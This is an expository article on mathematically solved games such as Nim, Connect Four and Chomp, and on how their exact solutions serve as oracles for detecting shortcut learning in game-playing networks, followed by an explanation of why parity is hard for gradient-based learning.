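# Mathematically solved games as ground truth for checking learned strategies

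## What does it mean to solve a game, and how is Nim solved?

A game is solved when someone has worked out exactly what happens under best play, either from the starting position or from every position. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two careful players always draw. Mathematicians and programmers have also solved Connect Four, checkers, Othello and Nim, an old game in which players take counters from heaps.

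Machine learning researchers use fully solved games because they can look up whether each move is the best one. In chess, nobody can say this for certain about most of a neural network's moves. Researchers can use the known answers to tell whether a system has learned the right rule or a shortcut, meaning a simpler rule that works in the positions the system usually encounters but fails in others. The exact solver or formula that supplies the answers is called an *oracle*.

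The theory covers finite two-player games in which players take turns, see everything, have exactly opposed interests and face no element of chance. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in every such game, either one player can win whatever the other does or both can avoid losing, as Garrido Merchán (2026) recounts in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*. So every position has a value, which is the outcome when both players play perfectly. A position is a *winning position` if the player to move can force a win. In a game without draws, every other position is a *losing position*. Zermelo's proof does not give the values, and finding them can take anywhere from a minute by hand to years of computing.

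### Three degrees of solution

Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, set out three definitions that researchers still use.

An *ultra-weak* solution gives the value of the starting position but need not include a strategy. The standard example is Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with stones. Hex cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy. This argument works for a board of any size but does not show where to put the first stone. Programs have since found explicit strategies for small boards. The survey talk *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (Müller,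 2023) lists every opening move as solved on boards up to 9 × 9.

A *weak* solution adds a strategy that secures the starting value against any opponent. Checkers is the best-known example. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play leads to a draw, and they built a program that never loses. The computation began in 1989. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the proof covers only those needed to establish the result. Takizawa (2023) gave a similar weak solution of Othello in *Othello is Solved*, showing that it is also a draw.

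A *strong* solution gives the value of every legal position and an optimal way to play from it. Connect Four has a strong solution for its standard board of seven columns and six rows. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, stored it as an 89.6-gigabyte table that lists each position as a win, a draw or a loss.

The difference between weak and strong solutions matters when a solution is used to check a learner's moves. A weak solution of a drawn game only has to guarantee the draw. If the opponent blunders, the strategy may miss a win and still count as a weak solution. Schaeffer and colleagues note that their own proof may not show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake. A learner makes mistakes all the time, so a weak solution will often give no reliable answer for the positions the learner reaches.

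*Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) defines an intermediate degree of solution, which covers every position that can arise when one player always makes a fixed choice of best move and the other plays any legal move. For Connect Four, this leaves about 9,000 times fewer positions than the full game. Such a solution should be enough to mark a learner's moves against a perfect opponent, since it includes every position the learner could move to. It would not be enough for a game between two learners, where both sides make mistakes.

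### Working backwards from the end

A small game with one heap of counters shows how the values are calculated. On each turn a player removes one, three or four counters, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

An empty heap is a losing position, because the player to move has nothing to take and the opponent has just won. A heap of one is winning, because the player can take it. A heap of two is losing, because the only legal move is to take one, which leaves the opponent a winning heap of one. Heaps of three, five and six are winning, because the player can leave two by taking one, three or four respectively. A heap of four is winning, because the player can take everything. The next losing heap is seven, because its three moves leave six, four or three, all winning for the opponent.

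| Counters in the heap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | loses | wins | loses | wins | wins | wins | wins | loses | wins | loses | wins |

The whole method rests on one rule. A position is winning if at least one move leads to a losing position, and losing if every move leads to a winning one. Games with draws need one more case: a position is a draw if no move wins but some move draws. Takizawa puts all of this in a single line. Score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, always from the side of the player to move, and write p·m for the position that move m produces from position p. Then, for any unfinished position,

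V(p) = the largest value of −V(p·m) over all legal moves m.

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A move is optimal exactly when it reaches that largest value. A position can have several optimal moves.

Programs do the same thing on a larger scale, in what is called retrograde analysis. As Müller describes it, the program first records all finished positions, then all positions one move from a win or a loss, then those two moves away, and so on until it finds nothing new. The rules of the game determine the result of the remaining positions, often a draw. Schaeffer and colleagues used this method for all 39 trillion checkers positions with ten pieces or fewer, and searched forward from the opening until they reached those positions. Böck worked back through Connect Four one move at a time, representing whole sets of positions as single logical formulas. This took 47 hours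 on one processor core.

Unlike the Connect Four table, the table for the little heap game has a pattern. The result for any heap depends only on the four entries before it, and the entries for 7, 8, 9 and 10 repeat those for 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the table must repeat every seven counters. Instead of the table, a player needs to remember only one rule, which is to leave a heap whose size has a remainder of zero or two when divided by seven. Nim also has a rule of this kind, but it is much less obvious.

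### The rules of Nim and Bouton's theorem

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player chooses one heap and removes one or more counters from it. The player who takes the last counter wins. Both players have the same legal moves in any position, which makes Nim an *impartial* game. Chess and Connect Four are *partisan* because each player has their own pieces.

The Harvard mathematician Charles Bouton named the game and set out its theory in a five-page paper, *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory* (1901). He writes the heap sizes in binary, one under the other, and checks whether each column holds an even number of ones. If they all do, the position is what he calls a safe combination, meaning it is safe to leave for the opponent.

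The modern form of the test uses the *nim-sum*, written ⊕, which adds the heap sizes in binary without carrying. Each digit of the result is 1 if its column has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Whether a count of ones is odd or even is its *parity*, which neural networks often fail to learn. Two equal numbers cancel, so x ⊕ x = 0. Bouton's example is the position with heaps of 9, 5 and 12, or 1001, 0101 and 1100 in binary. Every column has either two ones or none, so the nim-sum is zero.

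Bouton's theorem is that a Nim position is losing exactly when its nim-sum is zero. The proof takes two steps.

First, every move from a position with nim-sum zero makes the nim-sum nonzero. A move changes only one heap, and that heap's new size differs from its old size in at least one binary digit. In that digit's column, the number of ones changes by one, from even to odd, so the nim-sum is no longer zero.

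Second, from any position with a nonzero nim-sum s, at least one move makes the nim-sum zero. In the leftmost column where s has a 1, an odd number of heaps have a 1, so at least one heap does. If that heap has h counters, the move is to reduce it to h ⊕ s. This is legal because the digits to the left of the column don't change and the digit in the column drops from 1 to 0, which makes the number smaller whatever happens further right. The new nim-sum is s ⊕ h ⊕ (h ⊕ s), which cancels to 0.

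The empty table has nim-sum zero. A player who can leave a nim-sum of zero once can do so on every later turn, while the opponent always leaves a nonzero nim-sum and so can never clear the table. Since the counters must run out, the player who keeps leaving zero eventually clears the table and wins.

In Bouton's example, suppose the opponent takes two counters from the heap of nine. The heaps are now 7, 5 and 12, and the nim-sum is 14. Only the heap of twelve has a 1 in the leftmost column, and 12 ⊕ 14 = 2, so the winning reply is to take ten counters from it.

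Bouton also covers the version many people learn, in which whoever takes the last counter loses. The strategy stays the same until the normal move would leave only heaps of one counter. The player then leaves an odd number of these heaps instead of an even number.

### A worked position: [1, 3, 5, 7, 9]

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022), a study of how self-taught programs perform at Nim, illustrates the game with five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The heaps hold 25 counters in total, so there are 25 legal first moves.

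| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones | Heap ⊕ 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The fours and the twos cancel, leaving one eight and one of the five ones, so the nim-sum is 1001 in binary, or 9. The position is therefore winning, and the last column of the table shows how. To bring the nim-sum to zero, a player must change some heap to its own size ⊕ 9. For the first four heaps, that would mean adding counters. Only the heap of nine would shrink, to zero, so taking the whole heap is the only winning move of the 25 available.

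The opponent then faces [1, 3, 5, 7], which has nim-sum zero, and all sixteen legal moves lose. If they take two from the heap of seven, leaving [1, 3, 5, 5], the nim-sum becomes 2, and the only winning reply is to reduce the heap of three to one. That leaves [1, 1, 5, 5], where copying the opponent's moves in the matching heap wins.

Only one position in ten is losing. Each heap can hold anything from zero up to its starting size, which gives 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 10 = 3,840 positions. For any sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one size of the fifth makes the nim-sum zero, so 384 positions are losing. Removing any single counter from a losing position turns it into a winning one.

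### Grundy numbers and the Sprague–Grundy theorem

The theory of Nim also applies to other games. In the 1930s Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy independently found that every impartial game is equivalent to a game of Nim, provided that it must end and that the last player to move wins.

The link is a number attached to each position, called its *Grundy number*. A position with no moves has Grundy number 0. For any other position, it is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is not the Grundy number of a position one move away. If the moves lead to positions with Grundy numbers 0, 1 and 4, the position's Grundy number is 2. A single Nim heap of n counters has Grundy number n, because its moves lead to heaps with Grundy numbers 0 to n − 1.

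The earlier game, in which players take one, three or four counters, gives less predictable numbers. A heap of one can only become a heap of zero, so its number is 1. A heap of two can only become a heap of one, so 0 is missing and its number is 0. A heap of three can become a heap of two or zero, both numbered 0, so its number is 1. A heap of four can become a heap of three, one or zero, numbered 1, 1 and 0, so its number is 2. A heap of five can become a heap of four, two or one, numbered 2, 0 and 1, so its number is 3. The numbers for heaps of zero to six are 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 2. The losing heaps are exactly those numbered 0, and the sequence repeats every seven counters for the same reason as before.

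Grundy numbers are useful when players have several games and move in one of them each turn; for a single heap, it is enough to know which positions are winning and which are losing. By the Sprague–Grundy theorem, a position with Grundy number n behaves like a Nim heap of n counters in any such combination, and the Grundy number of the combination is the nim-sum of the separate numbers. The combination is losing exactly when that nim-sum is zero.

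In the same game, a heap of four counters is a win for the player to move, and so is a heap of six. Together the two heaps are a loss, because both have Grundy number 2, and 2 ⊕ 2 = 0. This result cannot be worked out from a table of wins and losses for single heaps. With heaps of four and five, the nim-sum is 2 ⊕ 3 = 1, and the winning move is to take one counter from the heap of five.

Bouton's two steps work for Grundy numbers almost unchanged. A move in one component always changes that component's Grundy number, because a position's number is by definition missing from the list of numbers it can reach. Any move from a nim-sum of zero therefore makes the nim-sum nonzero. If the nim-sum is not zero, Bouton's second step requires lowering one component's number to a particular smaller value. The definition guarantees that such a move exists, because every smaller number is on the list.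 Some moves may raise a Grundy number, as if a Nim player had added counters to a heap, but both steps still hold.

The theorem does not provide a quick way to find the numbers. In Nim they are the heap sizes, and finding a winning move takes only "a handful of XORs", according to Lynn's web notes *Nim* (XOR is the programmer's name for ⊕). Lynn adds that other impartial games can be hard to break into parts, and that computing their numbers then means searching a tree of positions. One such game is Sprouts, in which players join dots with lines that may not cross and add a new dot on each line. Müller reports that after a breakthrough in 2012 programs had solved it only for up to 44 starting dots, plus 46, 47 and 53. Zhou and Riis point to worse cases, Node Kayles and Geography, which are PSPACE-complete. A fast method for either would also be a fast method for every problem that a computer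 can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and few computer scientists expect one to exist. The theorem therefore applies to all impartial games, but only some of them have a fast oracle. It does not cover partisan games such as Connect Four.

### How an AlphaZero-style system learns a game

The systems that researchers most often check against these oracles follow the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero starts with the rules and no human games. Its main components are two neural networks, or one network with two outputs. The *policy network* takes a position and gives each move a probability, which is high for moves that look promising. The *value network* takes the same position and estimates who will win, as a number between −1 and 1. On [1, 3, 5, 7, 9], a perfect policy network would put all its probability on taking the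 whole heap of nine, and a perfect value network would output 1.

The system chooses its move by running a *tree search*, usually Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round starts at the current position and moves down the tree, picking the move at each step with the highest total of two terms. The first is the average value found below that move, and the second is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the policy network gives a higher probability and shrinks as the search visits them. When the search reaches a position that is new to the tree, the value network scores it, or the rules determine the score if the game is over. That score is added to the averages of all the moves on the path. After hundreds of rounds, the system plays the move it has visited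 most. The search can correct for bad networks near the end of a game, when it reaches finished positions, but early in a long game it relies almost entirely on the networks.

The training data come from *self-play*. The system plays whole games against itself and records, for each position, how often the search visited each move and who won. Training then shifts the policy network towards the visit counts and the value network towards the results. The improved networks guide a better search, which produces better games to learn from, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. The result of a game is only a proxy for the true value of its positions. If the system reaches a winning position, then blunders and loses, that position goes into the training data as a loss. Early on, when both sides play almost at random, a large share of the labels can be wrong, and the networks start to improve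 only if they can still learn something from them.

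## How can an exact solution show that a player has learned a shortcut?

A system that has learned a shortcut can get the same results as one that has learned the right rule.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many failures of neural networks under the name *shortcut learning*. Some image classifiers recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there.

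They also trained a small network, as a toy case, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but when the shapes swapped corners, it did no better than guessing. At least three rules fit the training pictures, because the network could go by shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). These rules all give the same answers on test pictures that follow the training pattern, so good results on those pictures don't show which rule the network learned.

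In a game, the *intended strategy* is a rule that the designer hopes the system will learn and that gives an optimal move in every position. A shortcut matches it only in the positions the system usually meets. Nobody can write down the intended rule for photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues say the same of most complex problems. They say a good test has a well-defined right answer, differs clearly from the training data, and is hard for current systems. A solved game has a well-defined right answer in every position, but the tester has to arrange the other two conditions.

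### Positions where the rules disagree

One way to expose a shortcut is to test cases where it and the intended rule give different answers. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which standard networks label an elephant. In a solved game, the tester looks for positions where the suspected shortcut's answer differs from the oracle's, and checks which one the player follows.

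The Nim rule "leave an even number of counters" depends only on the ones column of the binary heap sizes, because the total is even exactly when that column contains an even number of ones. A losing position has a nim-sum of zero, which requires an even number of ones in every column. Every losing position therefore has an even total, but so do many winning positions. If every heap holds a single counter, there are no other columns, so the total alone determines who is winning.

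The rule breaks down on [1, 2, 4]. There are seven legal moves, and four of them leave an even total:

| Move | Heaps left | Total | Nim-sum | Player who made the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the heap of one | 2, 4 | 6 | 6 | loses |
| Take one from the heap of two | 1, 1, 4 | 6 | 4 | loses |
| Take one from the heap of four | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 0 | wins |
| Take three from the heap of four | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 2 | loses |

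A single correct move here proves little, because a player who picks at random among the four moves that leave an even total will find it a quarter of the time. That player has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten such positions right in a row. Three of the six losing moves leave an even total and three leave an odd one, so a player who often goes wrong but almost always leaves an even total is probably following the even rule.

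Every winning move leaves an even total, so the even rule never forbids one. The rule and the exact solution can directly disagree about who is winning, so the tester can check that instead. The position [2, 4] has an even total, so the rule classes it as losing for the player to move. Its nim-sum is 6, so it is in fact winning, and the player should take two from the heap of four. A value network's estimate for this position has to agree with either the rule or the exact solution.

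This kind of test only rules out shortcuts that the tester has thought of. Suppose the player checks the last two binary columns instead of one. That rule is exact as long as no heap holds more than three counters, so a tester who used only such heaps would never detect it. But on [1, 2, 4] the rule allows two moves, only one of which wins, and it wrongly classes [4, 8] as a losing position.

Disagreements between a shortcut and the exact solution can also be rare. Garrido Merchán had a language model write game-playing networks by hand, starting from short lists of priorities and adding a stored exception wherever the list failed. For tic-tac-toe, the list (win if possible, otherwise block, and so on) needed exceptions in 80 of 4,520 positions, or 1.8%. A test on a hundred random positions would include about two of them. For a small version of Dots and Boxes, in which players draw lines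 and claim the boxes they complete, the list needed exceptions in 13.6% of positions. Declining to complete a box is sometimes the better move in that game, so the obvious rule of always completing one sometimes fails.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A *champion* gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, while an *expert* moves optimally from every legal position. These correspond roughly to weak and strong solutions of a game.

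The Nim board [2, 1, …, 1], with one heap of two and, say, a hundred heaps of one, is a clear example. The first player's only winning move is to take the whole heap of two. The players must then remove the remaining hundred counters one at a time, so the first player takes the last counter whatever either of them does. A first player who has memorised this one move will therefore win every game from this board.

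An expert must also know how to win when the heap of two is still there but some of the single counters have gone. If the number of single counters left is even, the only winning move is to take both counters from the heap of two. If it is odd, the only winning move is to take one of them. The memorised opening is right in exactly half of these positions, and choosing correctly means working out the parity of up to a hundred heaps. A champion who moves first never has to do this, but one who moves second might. If the opponent mistakenly begins by taking a single counter, 99 remain, and playing the memorised move lets the opponent win.

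Zhou and Riis expect a self-play system to become a champion on this board after little training without becoming an expert, because training gives it little reward for learning the general rule. They suspect that in some other games a champion must also be an expert, since the winning side can't keep the game to positions it knows.

Something similar seems to have happened in Chomp, an impartial game played on a rectangular grid. A player picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned top-left square loses. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style systems on several boards and printed some of the games move by move. In the printed games on the 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, the first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves one row and one column of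 equal length. Whenever the opponent then removes squares from the row or the column, the first player removes the same number from the other.

Kong and colleagues don't comment on the copying. It wins on every square board and gets a perfect score from the oracle throughout the game, but it doesn't help when the two arms are uneven or the middle of the board is still there. On an oblong board, the same opening leaves arms of different lengths, and the opponent can win by making them equal. We can't tell from the printed games whether these systems had learned anything beyond copying.

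### What each score leaves out

The simplest measure is the win rate, but it depends heavily on the opponent. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) had language models play Nim from [1, 3, 5, 7], a losing position for whoever starts. Each model started half its games. GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's smaller models, won 96 games out of 100 against a random player, 72 against a tree search that sometimes blundered, and 44 against a perfect player.

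The last figure makes GPT-5 nano look worse than it was, because even a perfect player could have won only 50 of those games. In Nim, a single mistake against a perfect opponent turns a win into a loss, so the six missing wins amount to six mistakes. GPT-5 nano moved optimally 95.5% of the time, making six errors in about 130 moves. A weak opponent can make a player look much better than it is. Garrido Merchán's hand-built network for standard Connect Four won more than 99% of its games against random play, but lost all 800 games against a program that looked four moves ahead.

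*Elo ratings* turn results against many opponents into a single number. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

so a player who is 200 points ahead should win about 76% of the time in a game without draws. After each game, the rating moves up or down in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score. Zhou and Riis start each new version of their system at 1,000 points and rate it against its predecessors. The result is relative to that group. If every version has the same blind spot, none of them will exploit it, and ratings can go on rising. On their largest Nim board the rating did rise for a time, although the policy network picked winning moves hardly more often than chance.

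The *oracle-match rate* is the share of a player's moves that are among the oracle's optimal moves. It gives every move the same weight, so a rate of 95% could mean one fatal mistake in every game of twenty moves, or several bad games among many perfect ones. The rate also depends on which moves the oracle counts as optimal. The Connect Four solver used by Kong and colleagues gives faster wins higher scores, so a move that wins more slowly than necessary counts as a mistake. An oracle that only separates wins, draws and losses would count that move as optimal, so match rates from the two oracles aren't comparable.

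Kong and colleagues add two measures that take the order of moves into account. The *first mistake* is the point at which the player first departs from the oracle. It measures how long the player keeps making optimal moves, but not how well it plays afterwards. Kong and colleagues average this measure only over games that contain a mistake, so a system can play more perfect games without improving its score. The *longest correct run* is the longest unbroken series of optimal moves. Long games allow longer runs, and a run can come mostly from the end of the game, when few choices remain.

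For a value network, the natural measure is how often it correctly tells winning positions from losing ones. The five-heap board [1, 3, 5, 7, 9] shows the problem with a single overall figure. Since nine in ten of its positions are winning, three rules for judging a position score as follows:

| Rule | Winning positions right | Losing positions right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every position winning | 100% | 0% | 90% |
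| Call a position losing if its total is even | 56% | 100% | 60% |
| Call a position losing if its nim-sum is zero | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first rule gives the same answer for every position, but it beats the even rule by 30 points. Zhou and Riis report that their value network reached 90% on this board. That figure alone doesn't show that the network had learned anything about Nim, because a constant answer would have done as well. They treat 50%, the score of a coin flip, as the chance level, but the constant answer is a harder baseline to beat. Separate figures for winning and losing positions would reveal whether the network was giving a constant answer.

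### Choosing which positions to count

Positions in which every move is optimal should not count, because no player can get them wrong. Rada and Lisý leave them out, which in Nim removes every losing position. If these positions counted, a random player could score close to 100% against a perfect opponent, because it would soon be in a losing position and stay there for the rest of the game, and every further move would count as optimal. Kong and colleagues also leave losing Chomp positions unmarked.

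The remaining positions vary in difficulty. A random move wins from [1, 3, 5, 7, 9] one time in 25, from [1, 2, 4] one time in seven, and from [2, 4] one time in six. A test's chance level is the average of these fractions over its positions.

A perfect score on a small test also doesn't rule out occasional mistakes. Several of the models that Rada and Lisý tested made no mistakes at Nim against the perfect opponent, but for one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, the 95% confidence interval went down to 97.4% correct moves, or about one mistake in forty.

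Finally, the result depends on where the test positions come from. In a perfectly played game of Nim, every second position is losing, compared with one in ten across the whole five-heap board. A player has also had the most practice with positions from its own games. Kong and colleagues trained one Chomp system with extra guidance from the oracle. In 60 complete games on a 10 × 11 board, all 793 of its marked moves were optimal. When they started it from positions reached by random moves, it found an optimal move in only 29 of 35, a weakness that the complete games had not revealed.

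### The right moves for unknown reasons

A player that moves optimally in all 3,840 positions of the five-heap board can't be using a shortcut on that board, since a shortcut fails somewhere. But it may not be computing nim-sums either, because a lookup table with the best move for each position would play just as well. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about image labels, which a table could reproduce without recognising anything.

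Garrido Merchán's network for three-heap Nim calculates the nim-sum and stores no positions, while the one for Wythoff's game, a relative of Nim in which a player may also take equal numbers from two heaps, relies on stored positions. Both play perfectly on the boards they were built for. The tic-tac-toe network never loses, although it uses a shortcut with 80 memorised exceptions.

How a player chooses its moves matters once it faces positions that haven't been checked. A table for five heaps, for example, has no entries for positions with six. Testers can look for shortcuts by training on small boards and testing on larger ones. The rule that checks two columns would fail once the heaps grew, while a player that computed the full nim-sum would still work. Some networks can't play on a larger board because they have one output for each move on a fixed board. Testers can instead keep some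 positions out of training, though this is awkward in self-play, where the system chooses its own positions.

Testers can also disguise the rules. Rada and Lisý turn tic-tac-toe into a game of claiming numbers from 1 to 9, in which the first player to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If a player plays the disguised version worse, some of its skill probably depended on the familiar form. If it plays just as well, the result is harder to interpret, because a language model may recognise tic-tac-toe and use what it has already learned about it.

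The most direct approach is to look inside the network. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to track the parity of a string of bits, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find which units carried the answer, they ran a network on one string and replaced the activity of a few units with their activity from a run on another string. If the output changed to match the second string, those units were enough to carry the parity. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

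They also built two systems, one with feedback loops and one without, that responded identically to every input after a set delay, so no number of tests of that response could tell them apart. But recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials.

It is less clear when two mechanisms count as different. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Small changes in the training set-up led to different algorithms, and some networks ran several at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later argued that these seemingly different circuits fit one general form. Both descriptions could be right at different levels of detail. A fairly coarse description should be enough to detect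 a shortcut in Nim, as long as it shows whether the player's answer depends on every binary column or only on some of them.

A network may use both a correct rule and a shortcut. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that language models combine many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, so a sound procedure and a superficial cue can both contribute to the same output. A network with a circuit that computes the nim-sum may still follow a cruder rule in some positions. Researchers can check which rule controls the move by testing positions where the two rules give different moves.

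## Why is parity hard for neural networks to learn?

Each binary digit of the nim-sum is the parity of one column of bits. Parity is easy to compute because a program can read a string of bits once, storing only whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. But neural networks often fail to learn it from examples.

Researchers study two versions of the problem. In *full parity*, all n bits count. In *parity on a hidden subset*, only k of the n bits count, and the learner has to find out which. The string 10110 has three ones, so its full parity is odd. If only the first and third bits count, both are ones, so the parity is even.

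Nim involves hidden subsets too. Zhou and Riis gave their system one bit for each counter, 1 if it was still on the board and 0 if it was gone. Suppose players always take counters from the same end of a heap. The ones digit of the nim-sum is then the parity of all the counters. The twos digit is the parity of every second counter in each heap, the fours digit of every fourth and the eights digit of every eighth. On the starting board [1, 3, 5, 7, 9], these subsets hold 25, 10, 4 and 1 counters. Only the first and last of those numbers are odd, so the nim-sum is 1001 in binary, or 9, as before. A network given only these bits and the results of games has to learn the subsets, or something equivalent.

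### Knowing most of the bits doesn't help

The table shows the parity of three bits when the third is hidden.

| First two bits | Parity if the third is 0 | Parity if the third is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | even | odd |
| 01 | odd | even |
| 10 | odd | even |
| 11 | even | odd |

Suppose three bits are each set by a fair coin flip. Someone who sees only the first two can only guess whether the number of ones is even or odd, because the third bit could make it either. The same is true of a hundred bits with one hidden. With most other rules, seeing some of the bits helps. For example, the first two bits are enough to predict whether most of the three are ones with 75% accuracy.

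Zhou and Riis call this property "statistical neutrality". They argue that covering a small part of a Nim position leaves no correlation between the visible part and the correct evaluation, whereas a partly covered Go or chess board usually still shows who is ahead. Whether this is true of a full Nim evaluation depends on which heap is covered. If the heap of nine is hidden on the five-heap board, the chance of a losing position is one in ten whatever the other heaps hold. But if the heap of one is hidden and the visible nim-sum is 2 or more, the position is certainly winning. The property holds exactly for individual binary digits of the nim-sum when the hidden bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1.

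### Why the gradient carries so little information

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training measures the loss, which is the network's average error on examples. It then calculates the *gradient*, which lists how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Finally, it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. Training can find the hidden subset only if different subsets produce noticeably different gradients.

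*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) shows that the gradients for different target parities hardly differ. The argument starts from the fact that the parities of any two different subsets of the bits are uncorrelated. If "even" is written as 1 and "odd" as −1, the product of the two parities is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the subsets. Over all possible strings, this product is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so it averages zero. A guess at the subset therefore scores no better than chance unless it is exactly correct, as *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out.

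Next, consider how the target affects the gradient. With a squared-error loss, the target enters only through its correlation with certain other functions, one for each weight, which describe how the network's output responds to that weight. No function can correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated ones, because the squares of its correlations add up to at most its own average square. There are 2ⁿ parities on n bits, so the average share is tiny. If the target is one of them at random, then at any setting of the weights,

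variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / 2ⁿ,

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't escape it unless G becomes enormous.

For n = 30, 2ⁿ is about 1.07 billion. The typical difference between gradients is the square root of the variance, so it is at most about G/33,000. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. Detecting the difference over this error would take a batch of roughly a billion examples, which is about the total number of 30-bit strings.

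Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained a network on parity. It had one hidden layer (a row of units between input and output) with ten times as many units as input bits, more than enough to represent every parity. After a fixed amount of training, accuracy was lower for longer strings, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing.

### Averages and equations

The theory behind this result dates to 1998, when Michael Kearns introduced *statistical query* algorithms. Each query returns the average of some quantity over all the data, with a small error, and the algorithm never has access to individual examples. Gradient descent on the full data roughly fits this description, since the gradient is an average. Kearns proved that, for any such algorithm, some parity takes exponentially many queries to learn.

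If only k of the n bits matter, the bound is on the order of nᵏ queries, according to Barak and colleagues. However, about k log n examples contain enough information to identify those bits. With three relevant bits out of 50, there are 19,600 possible subsets. Twenty random examples will usually rule out all the wrong ones, but the query bound is on the order of 125,000.

An algorithm that can use individual examples has a much easier time. Each example gives an equation in which the unknowns say whether each bit counts (1) or not (0), and sums record only odd or even. Suppose the strings 110 and 011 have odd parity and 111 has even parity. Then

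s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1, since −1 and 1 are both odd and only odd or even matters here. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0 and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the parity depends on the first and third bits. This method is Gaussian elimination, which is taught in school for solving simultaneous equations, and it needs only about n examples for n bits. With 30 bits, 40 random examples are sufficient more than 99.9% of the time.

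The method depends on every label being right, because one false equation can spoil the solution. Barak and colleagues note that even very rare errors are believed to make the problem hard for every algorithm. Finding k relevant bits among n would then take a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. Some cryptographic schemes rely on this presumed difficulty.

It is less certain how far the query bound applies to real training. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches instead of the full data. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the gradient argument does not prove that SGD fails, because the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from gradients on individual inputs. Researchers have specially designed a network in which SGD carries out Gaussian elimination. In *Limitations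 of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) call the link between query bounds and the resources training needs in practice "merely a heuristic". They give a learning problem for which SGD needs far fewer examples than the bound predicts.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses parity to prove that full-data gradient descent cannot efficiently learn everything that a fairly narrow network can represent. This worst-case bound shows only that some target is hard, and most targets could still be easy.

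### Parities on a few bits

Networks can learn a parity when only a few of the bits affect it. Barak and colleagues trained a range of small networks on strings of n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. With a suitable learning rate, and in some cases larger batches, every design reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of steps grew roughly like n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the query bound.

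Accuracy typically stayed near 50% for most of the run and then rose suddenly. In a million runs, none finished unusually early, and the finishing time depended mainly on the starting weights, which suggests that training is not a random search. Barak and colleagues found that the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits than for the others. This difference builds up long before accuracy improves, so measuring accuracy alone misses the early progress.

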